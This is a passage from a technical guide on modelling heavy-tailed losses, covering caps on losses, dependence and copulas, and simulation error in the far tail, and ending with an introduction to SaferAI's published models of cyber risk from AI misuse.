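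Pindyck rejects the fourth premise. Zero consumption usually means death, so marginal utility should become very large there, but he thinks it makes no sense to call it infinite. He suggests basing its maximum on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to avoid one expected death, or on a multiple of that value if future generations would be lost too.

*Bounded uncertainty and climate change economics* (Costello, Neubert, Polasky and Solow, 2010) challenges the assumption of unlimited uncertainty in the first two premises. It puts an upper bound on warming itself, which makes expected marginal utility finite even if the tail below the bound is fat.

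All three replies make expected marginal utility finite. The table uses Pindyck's example, with an eta of 2, to test whether they also determine its value, which is given as a multiple of today's level. The two middle columns hold marginal utility constant above the stated warming, which is equivalent to setting a minimum level of consumption. The last column truncates the distribution of warming at the stated level.

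| Limit set at | Consumption left | Exponential, marginal utility limited | Pareto, marginal utility limited | Pareto, warming limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 degrees | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 | 8.2 |
| 20 degrees | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 | 13.5 |
| 50 degrees | 2% | 13.0 | 39.3 | 25.6 |
| No limit | None | 13.0 | Infinite | Infinite |

With the fat tail, the result keeps rising as analysts raise the limit, wherever they apply it, but with the thin tail it hardly changes above 10 degrees. The level of the maximum also affects the result. If marginal utility triples at the 10-degree limit, because a catastrophe would also harm later generations, the Pareto figure rises from 12.8 to 22.7.

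The table also supports Pindyck's point that a fat tail does not always justify a stronger policy. When marginal utility stops rising at some temperature below about 10 degrees, the exponential distribution gives the higher figure because it puts more probability on moderate warming. He concludes that the whole distribution matters, along with the damage at each point.

The replies therefore rule out the theorem's literal conclusion, since no real benefit is infinite. They do not show that the benefit is small, or that an analyst can calculate it without knowing the bound. Weitzman had already described catastrophes for which prior knowledge "cannot place sufficiently narrow bounds on overall damages", and argued that a finite answer would still be highly sensitive to guesses about damage at temperatures nobody has experienced.

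### Reporting a maximum

An analyst should name the limit, say whose losses it bounds and give the evidence for it. A reader can check, for example, that a policy pays no more than $100 million. If the analyst chose a round number because larger losses seemed implausible, the analyst should label it as a judgement. Taleb observes that most natural and economic quantities have no known exact upper bound.

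Very different models can produce similar results under a single cap. The table shows mean severity for three curves from the running example under caps of $1 billion and $10 billion.

| Curve | Mean, $1 billion cap | Mean, $10 billion cap | Events that reach $1 billion | Share of the $1 billion-capped mean from events at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $26.4 million | $26.6 million | 0.05% | 2% |
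| Log-logistic | $28.9 million | $33.6 million | 0.28% | 10% |
| Pareto | $30.2 million | $71.3 million | 1.15% | 38% |

With the cap at $1 billion, the Pareto and lognormal means differ by only 14%. The difference between the distributions is clearer in the second column, and the last two columns show the reason for it. Under the Pareto, more than a third of the mean comes from events set to the maximum loss the analyst chose. Raising the cap by another $100 million would add about $1.1 million to the Pareto mean and less than $50,000 to the lognormal mean.

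The simulation can count these events without extra runs. In 10,000 simulated years of the example, about 11 events reach $1 billion under the Pareto. If the program redraws instead of capping, it should count the draws it rejects, because they can't be detected from the finished curve.

A percentile can also equal the cap. With the Pareto distribution and a $1 billion cap, the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss is $1 billion, because that percentile corresponds to the worst 1% of events and 1.15% of events reach the cap. A reader could easily mistake this maximum, which the analyst entered, for an estimate from the model.

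## Dependence between risks and between inputs

So far, the running example has had one kind of event and one severity curve. Most loss models combine several uncertain quantities, and the tail depends on how those quantities vary together. Simulation programs usually draw each quantity independently, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

A typical model assumes that the inputs multiplied within one scenario, such as the number of records stolen and the cost per record, are independent of each other. It makes the same assumption about losses added across scenarios, and about the number of loss events and their size.

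### Inputs multiplied within one scenario

Suppose severity is the product of two lognormal factors. If the logarithms of the two factors jointly follow a normal distribution, the product is also lognormal, and its sigma satisfies:

sigma² = sigma1² + sigma2² + 2 × r × sigma1 × sigma2

Here r is the correlation between the two logarithms, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they follow a straight line. Both factors in the table have a sigma of 1.

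| Correlation between the logarithms | Sigma of the product | Mean, as a multiple of the median | 99.9th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.41 | 2.7 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 1.55 | 3.3 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 4.5 | 211 |
| 1 (moving together) | 2.00 | 7.4 | 483 |

The median is the same in every row, but the 99.9th percentile is six times as high when the factors move together as when they are independent.

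The running example's sigma of 1.40 is almost the same as the sigma of the independent product. If an analyst had built the severity from two equal factors and wrongly treated them as independent, the true 99.9th percentile could be as high as $4.5 billion instead of $756 million. An expert who gives a range for the whole loss has, in principle, already allowed for any link between its parts. Splitting the loss into factors makes each one easier to estimate, but the analyst then has to specify how they are linked.

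Dependence between inputs can also shorten the tail. Large data breaches tend to cost less per record, so treating the number of records and the cost per record as independent would exaggerate the largest losses. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two, the 99.9th percentile in the table would be only 22 times the median.

### Losses added across scenarios

Suppose an organisation runs the same software in ten deployments, and each has a 5% yearly chance of a failure that costs $100 million. The mean yearly loss is $50 million whether or not the failures are independent, because dependence doesn't change the mean of a sum. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten deployments fail in the same year is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

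Now suppose a flaw in the shared software has a 0.5% chance each year of making all ten deployments fail together. To keep each deployment's total chance of failure at 5%, the analyst lowers its chance of failing on its own to 4.5%. The mean loss is still $50 million, but the chance of losing $1 billion is now about 1 in 200.

Including the shared flaw raises the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss from $400 million to $1 billion but leaves the 99th percentile at $300 million. An analyst who compared the model with a few decades of ordinary losses would probably miss the change.

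When one cause makes several components fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, list causes such as fire, flooding, vibration and a shared manufacturing history, and cite engineering experience that common causes often matter more than random hardware faults. They add that components designed to work independently may stop working independently in abnormal conditions such as a fire. A cloud supplier used by several departments, an AI model underneath several products, or a parameter that the analyst has misjudged for every risk could also act as a common cause.

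Shevchenko describes a general version, the common-shock model, for events that can happen more than once a year. Each risk's yearly count is the number of shared shocks plus the number of its own separate events, and both follow Poisson distributions. If shocks arrive at an average rate of c a year, and the total rates for two risks are a and b, then:

correlation between the two counts = c / √(a × b)

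The analyst can give each shock a probability of hitting each risk, since a flaw may not affect every deployment. Losses from the same shock may also be similar in size, and the analyst has to model this similarity separately.

Dependence between counts does not always change the tail much. Shevchenko reports that even perfect dependence between the yearly counts of two operational risks has a relatively small effect on capital. His example uses lognormal severities with a sigma of 2, so one very large loss can matter more than the number of losses. In the ten deployments, every failure causes the same loss, so the count determines the total.

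### How often losses happen and how large they are

Operational risk models typically treat frequency and severity as independent. The running example has at most one event a year, so this assumption causes no error if the expert's range describes the loss in years when an event happens.

The assumption fails if the expert describes severity under average conditions while most events happen under bad ones. Suppose security is weak in half the years. In those years the chance of an event is 15% and its median cost is $20 million, compared with 5% and $5 million in the other years. Severity has a sigma of 1.2 in both kinds of year. If the two are weighted equally, severity has a median of $10 million and a log-standard deviation of 1.39, almost exactly as in the running example, and the average chance of an event is still 10%.

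An analyst who combines these averages gets a mean yearly loss of $2.6 million and a 0.08% chance of losing more than $260 million. The correct figures are $3.3 million and 0.12%, because three-quarters of events happen in the years when they cost more.

When several events can happen in a year, bad conditions also make their severities rise together. Shevchenko models this with a factor that varies from year to year and shifts both the number of losses and their size. Losses are independent once the factor is known. In his examples, automation affects only frequency, changes in the law affect only severity, and system security affects both.

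### Correlation and copulas

Analysts usually describe dependence with a single correlation coefficient. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 2002) describes this as a natural measure for risks whose joint distribution is normal or, more generally, elliptical. It gives counterexamples showing that common beliefs about correlation fail outside the elliptical family.

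Pearson's correlation coefficient, the one usually used, can be small even when two losses depend completely on each other. If one lognormal loss has a sigma of 1 and another a sigma of 3, and they always fall at the same percentile, their Pearson correlation is only 0.16. Spearman's coefficient, which compares ranks instead of amounts, would be 1. Ferson and colleagues also show that two quantities can have a correlation of zero even though one largely determines the other.

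A copula describes the dependence completely. It is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, using each loss's percentile instead of its amount. If F and G are the distribution functions of losses X and Y, and C is the copula, then:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

The analyst can therefore choose the curve for each loss first and then the copula. The copula is C(u, v) = u × v for independent losses and C(u, v) = min(u, v) for losses that always move together.

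The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the normal distribution. To simulate two losses, the program draws two normal values with a chosen correlation, converts each to its percentile, and looks up the loss at that percentile on the corresponding severity curve. Clemen and Reilly (1999) proposed it for decision and risk analysis because experts need only supply correlations. In a sceptical paper on the rapid rise of copulas, Mikosch (2006) noted that the rating agency Moody's was using the Gaussian copula for credit risk and supplying software for it to many financial institutions.

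The ten deployments show what a Gaussian copula can miss. Under the shared flaw, the correlation between any two deployments' failures is only 0.095. A Gaussian copula reproduces this correlation if its underlying normal variables have a correlation of about 0.30. The shared-flaw and copula models then give the same failure probability for each deployment, the same pairwise correlation, and the same mean loss ($50 million) and standard deviation ($94 million).

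| Yearly loss of at least | Independent | Shared flaw | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| $300 million | 1.2% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| $500 million | 0.006% | 0.50% | 0.75% |
| $800 million | 1 in 600 million | 0.50% | 0.03% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.50% | 1 in 95,000 |

Losses of $300 million or $500 million are more likely under the Gaussian copula than under the shared flaw, but the failure of all ten is almost 500 times less likely. Pairwise correlations determine the variance of the total, but not whether that variance comes from several moderate clusters or one rare catastrophe.

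### Tail dependence

The coefficient of tail dependence measures how likely extreme losses are to occur together. It is the probability that one loss exceeds a given percentile of its own distribution, given that the other exceeds the same percentile of its own, in the limit as that percentile approaches 100%. For the Gaussian copula, the coefficient is zero at any correlation below 1.

The t copula gives a different result because the program divides the same two correlated normal values by one shared random number, which turns them into values from Student's t. When that number is close to zero, both values become extreme. For each copula, the table shows the chance that the second loss exceeds the stated percentile if the first does, with a correlation of 0.5 between the normal values.

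| Percentile | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The copulas are fairly close at the 95th percentile but differ by a factor of about five at the 99.9th. Data help little in choosing between them, because joint extremes are rarer than extremes of a single loss. The t copula has some tail dependence even at zero correlation, where the limit is about 8%.

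Software often chooses the form of dependence between inputs without telling the user. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, found that most programs used a single algorithm to impose correlations, and that the choice of algorithm could substantially change the results. Ferson and colleagues object to Monte Carlo simulation in general for the same reason, since it can produce a requested correlation only by picking one of the infinitely many forms of dependence that have that correlation. Their list of myths includes the idea that an analyst can test the effect of dependence by varying the correlation coefficient.

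If the analyst can name a shared cause, such as the software flaw, simulating it directly is usually better. A security engineer can judge the chance that a flaw affects every deployment, but would struggle to estimate the degrees of freedom of a t copula.

### When one loss dominates the total

Heavy tails also change how independent losses add up. For a lognormal or a power law, a very large total usually comes from one very large loss and not from several moderately large ones. For n independent losses from the same such distribution and a large enough x:

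P(total > x) ≈ n × P(one loss > x)

When the losses from two independent events with the running example's lognormal severity total more than $1 billion, one of them exceeds $1 billion by itself about 93% of the time. Under the triangular distribution limited to $100 million, two losses can total $150 million only if each is at least $50 million.

This determines how much an organisation gains by pooling risks, that is, by exchanging one whole loss for equal shares in several independent ones. The average of n losses exceeds x when their total exceeds n × x. For a power law with tail index alpha, a single loss is n^alpha times less likely to exceed n × x than to exceed x, so in the far tail:

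P(average of n losses > x) ≈ n^(1 − alpha) × P(one loss > x)

Pooling ten losses reduces the chance of an extreme result by about two-thirds when alpha is 1.5 and makes no difference when alpha is 1. The Pareto in the running example has an alpha of 0.64, so pooling makes an extreme result 2.3 times as likely.

Pal and colleagues give three cases in which the result is exact. The average of n independent normal losses has 1/√n times the spread of a single loss. For Cauchy losses, which have a tail index of 1, the average has the same spread as a single loss. For Lévy losses, which have a tail index of 0.5, the average has n times the spread.

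Infinite means can also make a cautious-looking rule understate risk. Under Basel II, banks that could not validate their assumptions about correlations between groups of risks had to add up the groups' 99.9th percentiles. As Shevchenko points out, this is equivalent to assuming that the groups' yearly losses move together perfectly. For two yearly risks like the running example with Pareto severities, the rule gives $2.5 billion. If the risks are independent, the 99.9th percentile of their total is about $3.7 billion. Two independent risks give two chances of an enormous loss, and when the tail is this heavy, the extra chance raises the percentile more than having both losses happen at once would.

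### Bounds without a dependence assumption

An analyst who knows the separate distributions but not how they are related can calculate the highest and lowest possible results. For two events with probabilities a and b, the chance that both happen must satisfy:

max(a + b − 1, 0) ≤ P(both happen) ≤ min(a, b)

By the same reasoning, the chance that all ten deployments fail is between zero and 5%. The 99.9th percentile of yearly loss is $100 million if no two ever fail in the same year and $1 billion if all ten always fail together.

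For two losses X and Y, the total can exceed z only if X exceeds some amount x or Y exceeds z − x. This gives an upper bound:

P(X + Y > z) ≤ P(X > x) + P(Y > z − x)

The inequality holds for every x, so the analyst uses the x that makes the right-hand side smallest. Ferson and colleagues trace the problem to Andrey Kolmogorov and note that later algorithms made the bounds practical to compute. Their method, probability bounds analysis, also allows for uncertain inputs by representing each one as a probability box, a pair of curves between which its true distribution lies.

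The table applies the bounds to two yearly risks, each identical to the running example with lognormal severity.

| Relationship between the two risks | 99.9th percentile of the total |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | $260 million |
| Independent | $371 million |
| Moving together | $520 million |
| Highest possible | $736 million |

The 99.9th percentile of the total loss is highest when the worst 0.1% of years pair the largest losses from one risk with more moderate extreme losses from the other. Each of those years then costs at least $736 million. When the losses move together, the very largest losses from both risks fall in the same few years, far beyond the 99.9th percentile, which leaves the percentile itself lower. The 99.9th percentile of the total can therefore be higher than the sum of the separate 99.9th percentiles, even when the means are finite.

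The bounds are wider for products. For the two lognormal factors with a sigma of 1, the 99.9th percentile can range from about 1 to 721 times the median. The lower end occurs when one factor falls exactly as the other rises, which leaves the product almost constant.

Knowing the correlation may not narrow the bounds much. Ferson and colleagues tested the sum of two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Knowing that the correlation was zero did not narrow the bounds in the tails at all, and a correlation of 0.5 left them almost as wide. Knowing that the two quantities tend to be large together also helped least in the tails. The deployments are an easier case, because all ten cannot fail together more often than any given pair does. A correlation of 0.095 implies that a given pair fails together in 0.70% of years, which cuts the upper bound for all ten from 5%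 to 0.70%. That bound is still consistent with both the shared flaw's 1 in 200 and the Gaussian copula's 1 in 95,000.

The upper and lower bounds may require relationships between the risks that have no plausible cause, so they are poor central estimates. They are most useful for testing reserves. An organisation that could survive a loss of $736 million can conclude that its reserves are adequate at the 99.9th percentile without knowing how the two risks are related.

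### When correlation makes little difference

Analysts can sometimes leave correlations out. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb about when this is safe. They used standard formulas for combining errors and covered normal and lognormal inputs with linear correlations. According to Ferson and colleagues, their advice applies to small correlations and to estimates of the mean.

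The formula for two lognormal factors shows why those conditions matter. Correlation multiplies the mean of the product by exp(r × sigma1 × sigma2), which is close to 1 if either factor varies little. If both sigmas are 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 raises the mean by 2% but the 99.9th percentile by 22%.

Correlation also matters less when one input is much more uncertain than the rest. *Limiting the propagation of error in probabilistic risk assessment*, which uses mercury pollution from coal as its example, found that the most widely spread input largely determines the spread of the result. If one factor has a sigma of 1.4 and the other 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the 99.9th percentile by 16%, compared with 167% when both sigmas are 1.

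In the far tail, correlations between inputs can affect the result more than the choice of input distributions, although *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* (Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg, 1995) concluded that the choice of distributions probably matters more than including or omitting correlations. Replacing the running example's lognormal with a log-logistic raises the 99.9th percentile of severity 2.9-fold. For two lognormal factors, each with a sigma of 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the 99.9th percentile of their product 2.7-fold, and a perfect correlation raises it sixfold.

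Ferson and colleagues object that risk analysts have applied the 1992 advice far too broadly, because many models are not simple sums, real dependence is more complicated than a correlation coefficient, and analysts usually care more about tails than means. For the ten deployments, leaving out the shared flaw understates the chance of a $1 billion loss by a factor of about 50 billion. This happens even though the example meets the conditions for ignoring correlation, since the model is a sum, the correlation is below 0.1, and the mean is exactly right without it.

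## Simulation error in the far tail

Most of the running example's figures come from formulas. A simulation only approximates them, because it uses a limited number of random draws. More trials reduce the random error, but they cannot correct a badly chosen distribution. With a million simulated years, the triangular distribution limited to $100 million gives a 99.9th percentile of yearly loss of $91 million, with a standard error of about $150,000. The lognormal gives $260 million, with a standard error of about $4 million. The gap between these estimates comes from the choice of distribution, so more trials would not close it.

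### Counting the years beyond a percentile

In 10,000 simulated years, the running example produces about 1,000 losses. Only about ten of those years lie beyond the 99.9th percentile, and about one lies beyond the 99.99th.

If p is the yearly chance of exceeding some loss and n is the number of simulated years, the number of years above that loss has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative standard error of the simulated chance:

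relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

| Simulated years | Years beyond the 99.9th percentile | Error for a 0.1% chance | Error for a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 3% |

Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many trials. For very rare losses, a short run cannot give an estimate close to the true probability. Under the lognormal, a yearly loss above $1 billion has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. About 61% of 10,000-year runs contain no such year, so their estimate is zero. The rest contain at least one, so their estimate is 1 in 10,000 or more, at least twice the true figure.

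### A confidence interval for a simulated percentile

An analyst can measure the error in a percentile without knowing the true curve. Each simulated year has a chance q of falling below the true percentile (0.999 for the 99.9th), so the number of years below it follows a binomial distribution. Shevchenko uses this to find two simulated losses that should lie either side of the true percentile. With the years sorted from smallest to largest, the ranks for a 95% interval are:

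lower rank = nq − 1.96 × √(nq(1 − q)), rounded down

upper rank = nq + 1.96 × √(nq(1 − q)), rounded up

For 10,000 years and the 99.9th percentile, nq is 9,990 and the margin is 6.2, so the ranks are 9,983 and 9,997, which are the 18th and 4th largest losses. For 100,000 years, nq is 99,900 and the margin is 19.6, so the ranks are 99,880 and 99,920.

The table shows typical intervals for the running example, where the true percentile is $260 million with the lognormal and $1.24 billion with the Pareto.

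| Simulated years | Ranks, counted from the largest loss | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18th and 4th | $190 million to $410 million | $0.5 billion to $5.2 billion |
| 100,000 | 121st and 81st | $235 million to $290 million | $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1,063rd and 939th | $251 million to $268 million | $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion |

Shevchenko says the formula works very well when nq(1 − q) is at least about 50, and recommends at least 100,000 trials for the 99.9th percentile. With 10,000 trials, nq(1 − q) is only 10. An exact binomial calculation shows that the interval then has about a 97.5% chance of containing the true percentile, so it is slightly wider than necessary.

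The Pareto's intervals are wider because its tail falls more slowly. The relative error of a percentile is roughly the relative error of the exceedance probability divided by Fackler's local Pareto alpha. After 10,000 simulated years, the error is about 17% for the lognormal and 49% for the Pareto, but less than 2% for the triangular distribution limited to $100 million. A bounded distribution can therefore look very precise after a short run simply because it excludes the largest losses.

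### Why the mean can be worse

The mean depends on the size of every loss, including those too rare to appear in the run. For n independent lognormal losses, the relative standard error of their average is √((exp(sigma²) − 1) / n), which grows quickly with sigma. The table also shows the error for simulated years with a 10% chance of one loss.

| Sigma | Error after 10,000 losses | Error after 10,000 years | Years needed for a 5% error |
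|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 2.5% | 8.4% | 28,000 |
| 2.00 | 7.3% | 23% | 220,000 |
| 2.41 | 18% | 58% | 1.3 million |
| 3.06 | 108% | 341% | 47 million |

At a sigma of 3.06, close to the value that fits some recorded cyber losses, the standard error exceeds the mean even after 10,000 simulated losses.

*Risk Quantification Prototype* uses this sigma for its cybersecurity breaches. It simulates 50,000 years and reports a mean yearly loss of $6,993,298. The exact mean for its parameters is about $8.07 million, and an estimate from 50,000 simulated years has a standard error equal to 97% of that figure. Breaches costing more than $41 billion account for 21% of the exact mean, but half of all runs this long contain none. Those runs give an average yearly loss of about $6.4 million. Roughly 70% of all runs underestimate the exact mean, and a few overestimate it by a wide margin.

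The exact mean may not be a better figure for the organisation, since few could lose $41 billion. The analyst needs to decide on the maximum possible loss before worrying about the simulation error.

Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, met the same problem in electric currents through very thin insulating layers. They found that the most likely value of an average is well below the true mean until the number of draws is much larger than exp(sigma²) − 1. They derived this rule for sigma up to about 1, so it is only a rough guide at a sigma of 3, where exp(sigma²) − 1 is about 8,000.

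A run's estimate of its own standard error is an unreliable guide to its simulation error because it depends on squared losses, which are even more concentrated in the tail than the losses themselves. At a sigma of 3.06, half of the average squared loss comes from losses with a chance of less than one in 2 billion. Almost every run misses these losses and so underestimates its standard error.

### When the variance or the mean is infinite

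When losses follow a power law with an alpha between 1 and 2, their variance is infinite. The average of the simulated losses still approaches the true mean, but more slowly, because its typical error with n trials shrinks in proportion to n^(1/alpha − 1) instead of 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many trials when the variance is finite, eight times as many when alpha is 1.5, and 24 times as many for the example's log-logistic, which has an alpha of 1.28.

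The usual interval of two standard errors also stops working. *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) notes that the sum of Pareto losses approaches a normal distribution when alpha is above 2, but a non-normal stable law when alpha is between 1 and 2. This law has a power-law tail, so large errors remain fairly common. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the sample mean's sensitivity to a single outlier, which heavy tails produce much more often.

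If alpha is 1 or below, the distribution has no finite mean for the simulated average to approach. Romeo and colleagues show that for alpha below 1, the largest of n draws typically dominates their sum, which grows in proportion to n^(1/alpha). For the example's Pareto, with alpha of 0.64, simulating ten times as many years raises the typical average about 3.7-fold. The running average drifts down while ordinary losses accumulate, then jumps when an enormous one arrives. An analyst who stops the simulation between jumps may think the average has settled. The rank-based interval still works for percentiles.

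A lognormal has no tail index, so the index can't be used to compare it with a power law. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) instead measures fat tails by how quickly averages settle as the sample grows, on a scale from 0 for a normal distribution to 1 for the fattest possible tail. The measure applies only to distributions with a finite mean.

### Getting more from the same number of trials

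The easiest way to reduce the error in the running example is to skip the 90% of years without an event. The analyst draws 10,000 severities, finds the share above each loss and multiplies it by 0.10. About 100 of the draws exceed the 99th percentile of severity, which is the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss. The error in the estimated chance of exceeding that loss falls from 32% to 10%, the same as with 100,000 simulated years.

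With stratified sampling, the program divides the probability scale into 10,000 equal bands, picks a random point in each and looks up the loss at that percentile. Every run then has exactly 100 severities above the 99th percentile. However, the top band contains a single draw, which could be anywhere above $1.8 billion under the lognormal, so stratification does little to reduce simulation error in the estimated mean of a very heavy tail.

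Stratifying several inputs together soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs with ten bands each have 10 billion combinations. Latin hypercube sampling stratifies each input separately and then pairs the bands at random. This works well when the result is close to a sum of separate effects, but less well when an extreme loss requires several high inputs at once. In 10,000 trials with two independent inputs, about 25 trials have both inputs above their 95th percentiles. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the standard deviation of that count only slightly, from 5.0 with ordinary sampling to 4.75.

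The rank-based interval assumes independent draws, which neither method produces. The analyst can instead repeat the whole run several times and measure how much the results vary.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately draws too many large losses, then gives each one a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose the analyst wants the chance of a yearly loss above $1 billion under the example's lognormal, which has a mu of 16.12 and a sigma of 1.40:

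1. Draw 10,000 severities from a lognormal with the same sigma but a mu of 20.72, the natural logarithm of $1 billion. About half of them exceed $1 billion.
2. Give each draw above $1 billion a weight equal to the original curve's density at that loss divided by the new curve's density. A draw of exactly $1 billion has a weight of 0.0045, and a draw of $2 billion has one of 0.0009.
3. Give all other draws a weight of zero, and average all 10,000 weights. The result is close to 0.0005, the chance that an event costs more than $1 billion.
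4. Multiply by the 10% chance of an event, which gives 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

The relative standard error is about 1.9%. An ordinary simulation would need about 54 million years to match it.

How well the method works depends on where the analyst places the new distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the method needs roughly exp(D) draws. For a rare event, D is the average logarithm of the ratio of the original density, restricted to that event, to the sampling density, taken over outcomes in which the event happens. For losses above $1 billion, exp(D) is about 4 when sampling from the shifted lognormal and 2,000 when sampling from the original. The method starts to work at roughly that many draws, but exp(D) is not the number needed for a 2% error. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025)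 reaches the same requirement for rare events and describes what happens with fewer draws.

Draws that suit one part of the curve can be poor for another. The same 10,000 shifted draws estimate the chance of a severity above $10 million with an error of about 10%, against 1% for ordinary draws. If the analyst centred the draws on $100 billion, reproducing the whole original curve would take about 2.5 billion of them. The variance of the weighted draws might not reveal the problem, and Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using it to judge whether an estimate has converged. They mention drawing from a mixture of distributions as one alternative. If half of the mixture's draws come from the original curve, no weight can exceed 2.

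Heavy tails also rule out the textbook method, exponential tilting, which multiplies the original density by exp(theta × x) for some positive theta. Tzaninis and Bozikas (2026) point out in *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model* that this requires a finite mean of exp(theta × x), which heavy-tailed losses do not have. Shifting the logarithm of the loss, as in the example, avoids the problem. For a Pareto, the analyst can draw from another Pareto with a lower tail index.

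Even a very precise estimate depends on the chosen input distribution. Replacing the lognormal with the log-logistic that fits the same expert range raises the estimated chance that annual losses reach $1 billion from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 3,600.

### Calculating the curve without simulation

The running example has at most one event a year, so the analyst can multiply the severity curve by 0.10 and avoid simulation error. When several events can happen in a year, the analyst can use numerical methods to calculate the distribution of their total loss almost exactly.

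Panjer recursion rounds losses to a grid, such as multiples of $1,000, and calculates the chance of each total from the chances of smaller totals. It works for Poisson, binomial and negative binomial frequencies. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) also starts from a grid. It transforms the severity probabilities so that adding independent losses becomes multiplication, applies the frequency distribution, and converts the result back.

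Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, compared these methods with simulation on an ordinary laptop of the time. The figures below are for an average of 0.1 events a year, with severities that follow either a lognormal with a sigma of 2 or a generalized Pareto with an infinite mean.

| Method | Lognormal: 99.9th percentile | Infinite mean: 99.9th percentile | Time for each |
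|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100 million years | 105.45 (standard error 0.26) | 99.9 (standard error 0.3) | About 3 minutes |
| FFT | 105.36 | 99.352 | Less than 0.2 seconds |
| Panjer recursion | 105.36 | 99.352 | 7 to 8 seconds |

Shevchenko estimates that simulation would need several days to reach the five significant digits that the other methods achieve. In a similar comparison, *GEMAct* (2023), which describes a Python package for insurance modelling, found that FFT and recursion were about equally accurate but FFT was much faster.

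With FFT, any probability beyond the end of the grid wraps around and reappears as error among the smaller losses. In Shevchenko's test with 100 events a year, a short grid gave a 99.9th percentile of 5,117 instead of 5,851.5, the correct figure for that grid spacing. Shrinking the tail before the calculation and reversing the change afterwards restored the correct result. According to *Computing Tails of Compound Distributions Using Direct Numerical Integration* (2009), this may not be enough when losses are frequent and heavy-tailed, because the grid has to be both long and fine. FFT and Panjer recursion are also hard to apply to dependent risks, which are easy to simulate.

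The formula that matches yearly percentiles to severity percentiles can help check simulations of heavy-tailed losses. If the average number of events replaces the yearly event probability, the formula gives 104.9 for Shevchenko's lognormal, within 0.5% of the exact answer. A simulated percentile far from 104.9 suggests too few trials or a mistake in the program.

### What a fixed seed does

A program generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Reusing the seed produces the same draws and therefore the same curve, so a colleague can reproduce the result. Using the same seed also helps when comparing two safeguards, because both simulations can use the same random events.

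Fixing the seed repeats the same error in the curve on every run and does not reduce it. With 10,000 simulated years of the running example, about a third of seeds give a 99.9th percentile below $225 million or above $315 million, compared with the true $260 million. An analyst could also try several seeds and keep the most convenient result. Running the model with 20 different seeds and reporting the spread would show how much the choice of seed matters.

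### Where to end the plotted curve

A simulated exceedance curve usually extends to the largest loss in the run, although a single year determines that point. A reasonable rule is to end the curve at the 50th largest simulated year, where the relative error of the exceedance chance is about 14%. The choice of 50 is a judgement based on Shevchenko's condition for the percentile interval.

| Simulated years | Lowest yearly chance to plot | Last percentile to plot |
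|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 99.5th |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 99.9th |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 99.95th |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.995th |

With stratified or importance sampling, the analyst can end the curve where repeated runs vary by more than the same 14%. The chart should state the number of trials and show the confidence interval for any percentile used in a decision.

With 10,000 years, the running example's curve would end at about $100 million, which is also the expert's upper figure. More trials or an exact calculation would justify extending it, but the chart should mark everything beyond $100 million as a result of the chosen distribution.

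## Distributions used in published AI loss models

Models of losses from AI need the same choices of curve, maximum and dependence as other loss models, but there are far fewer recorded losses on which to base those choices. The research organisation SaferAI published a detailed example in two companion papers in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to attackers who use AI.

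### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

The cyber paper's scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. In each scenario the model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

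To succeed, an attacker must complete several steps, such as getting into a network and taking over an administrator's account. The model calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step given success at the previous one. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics.

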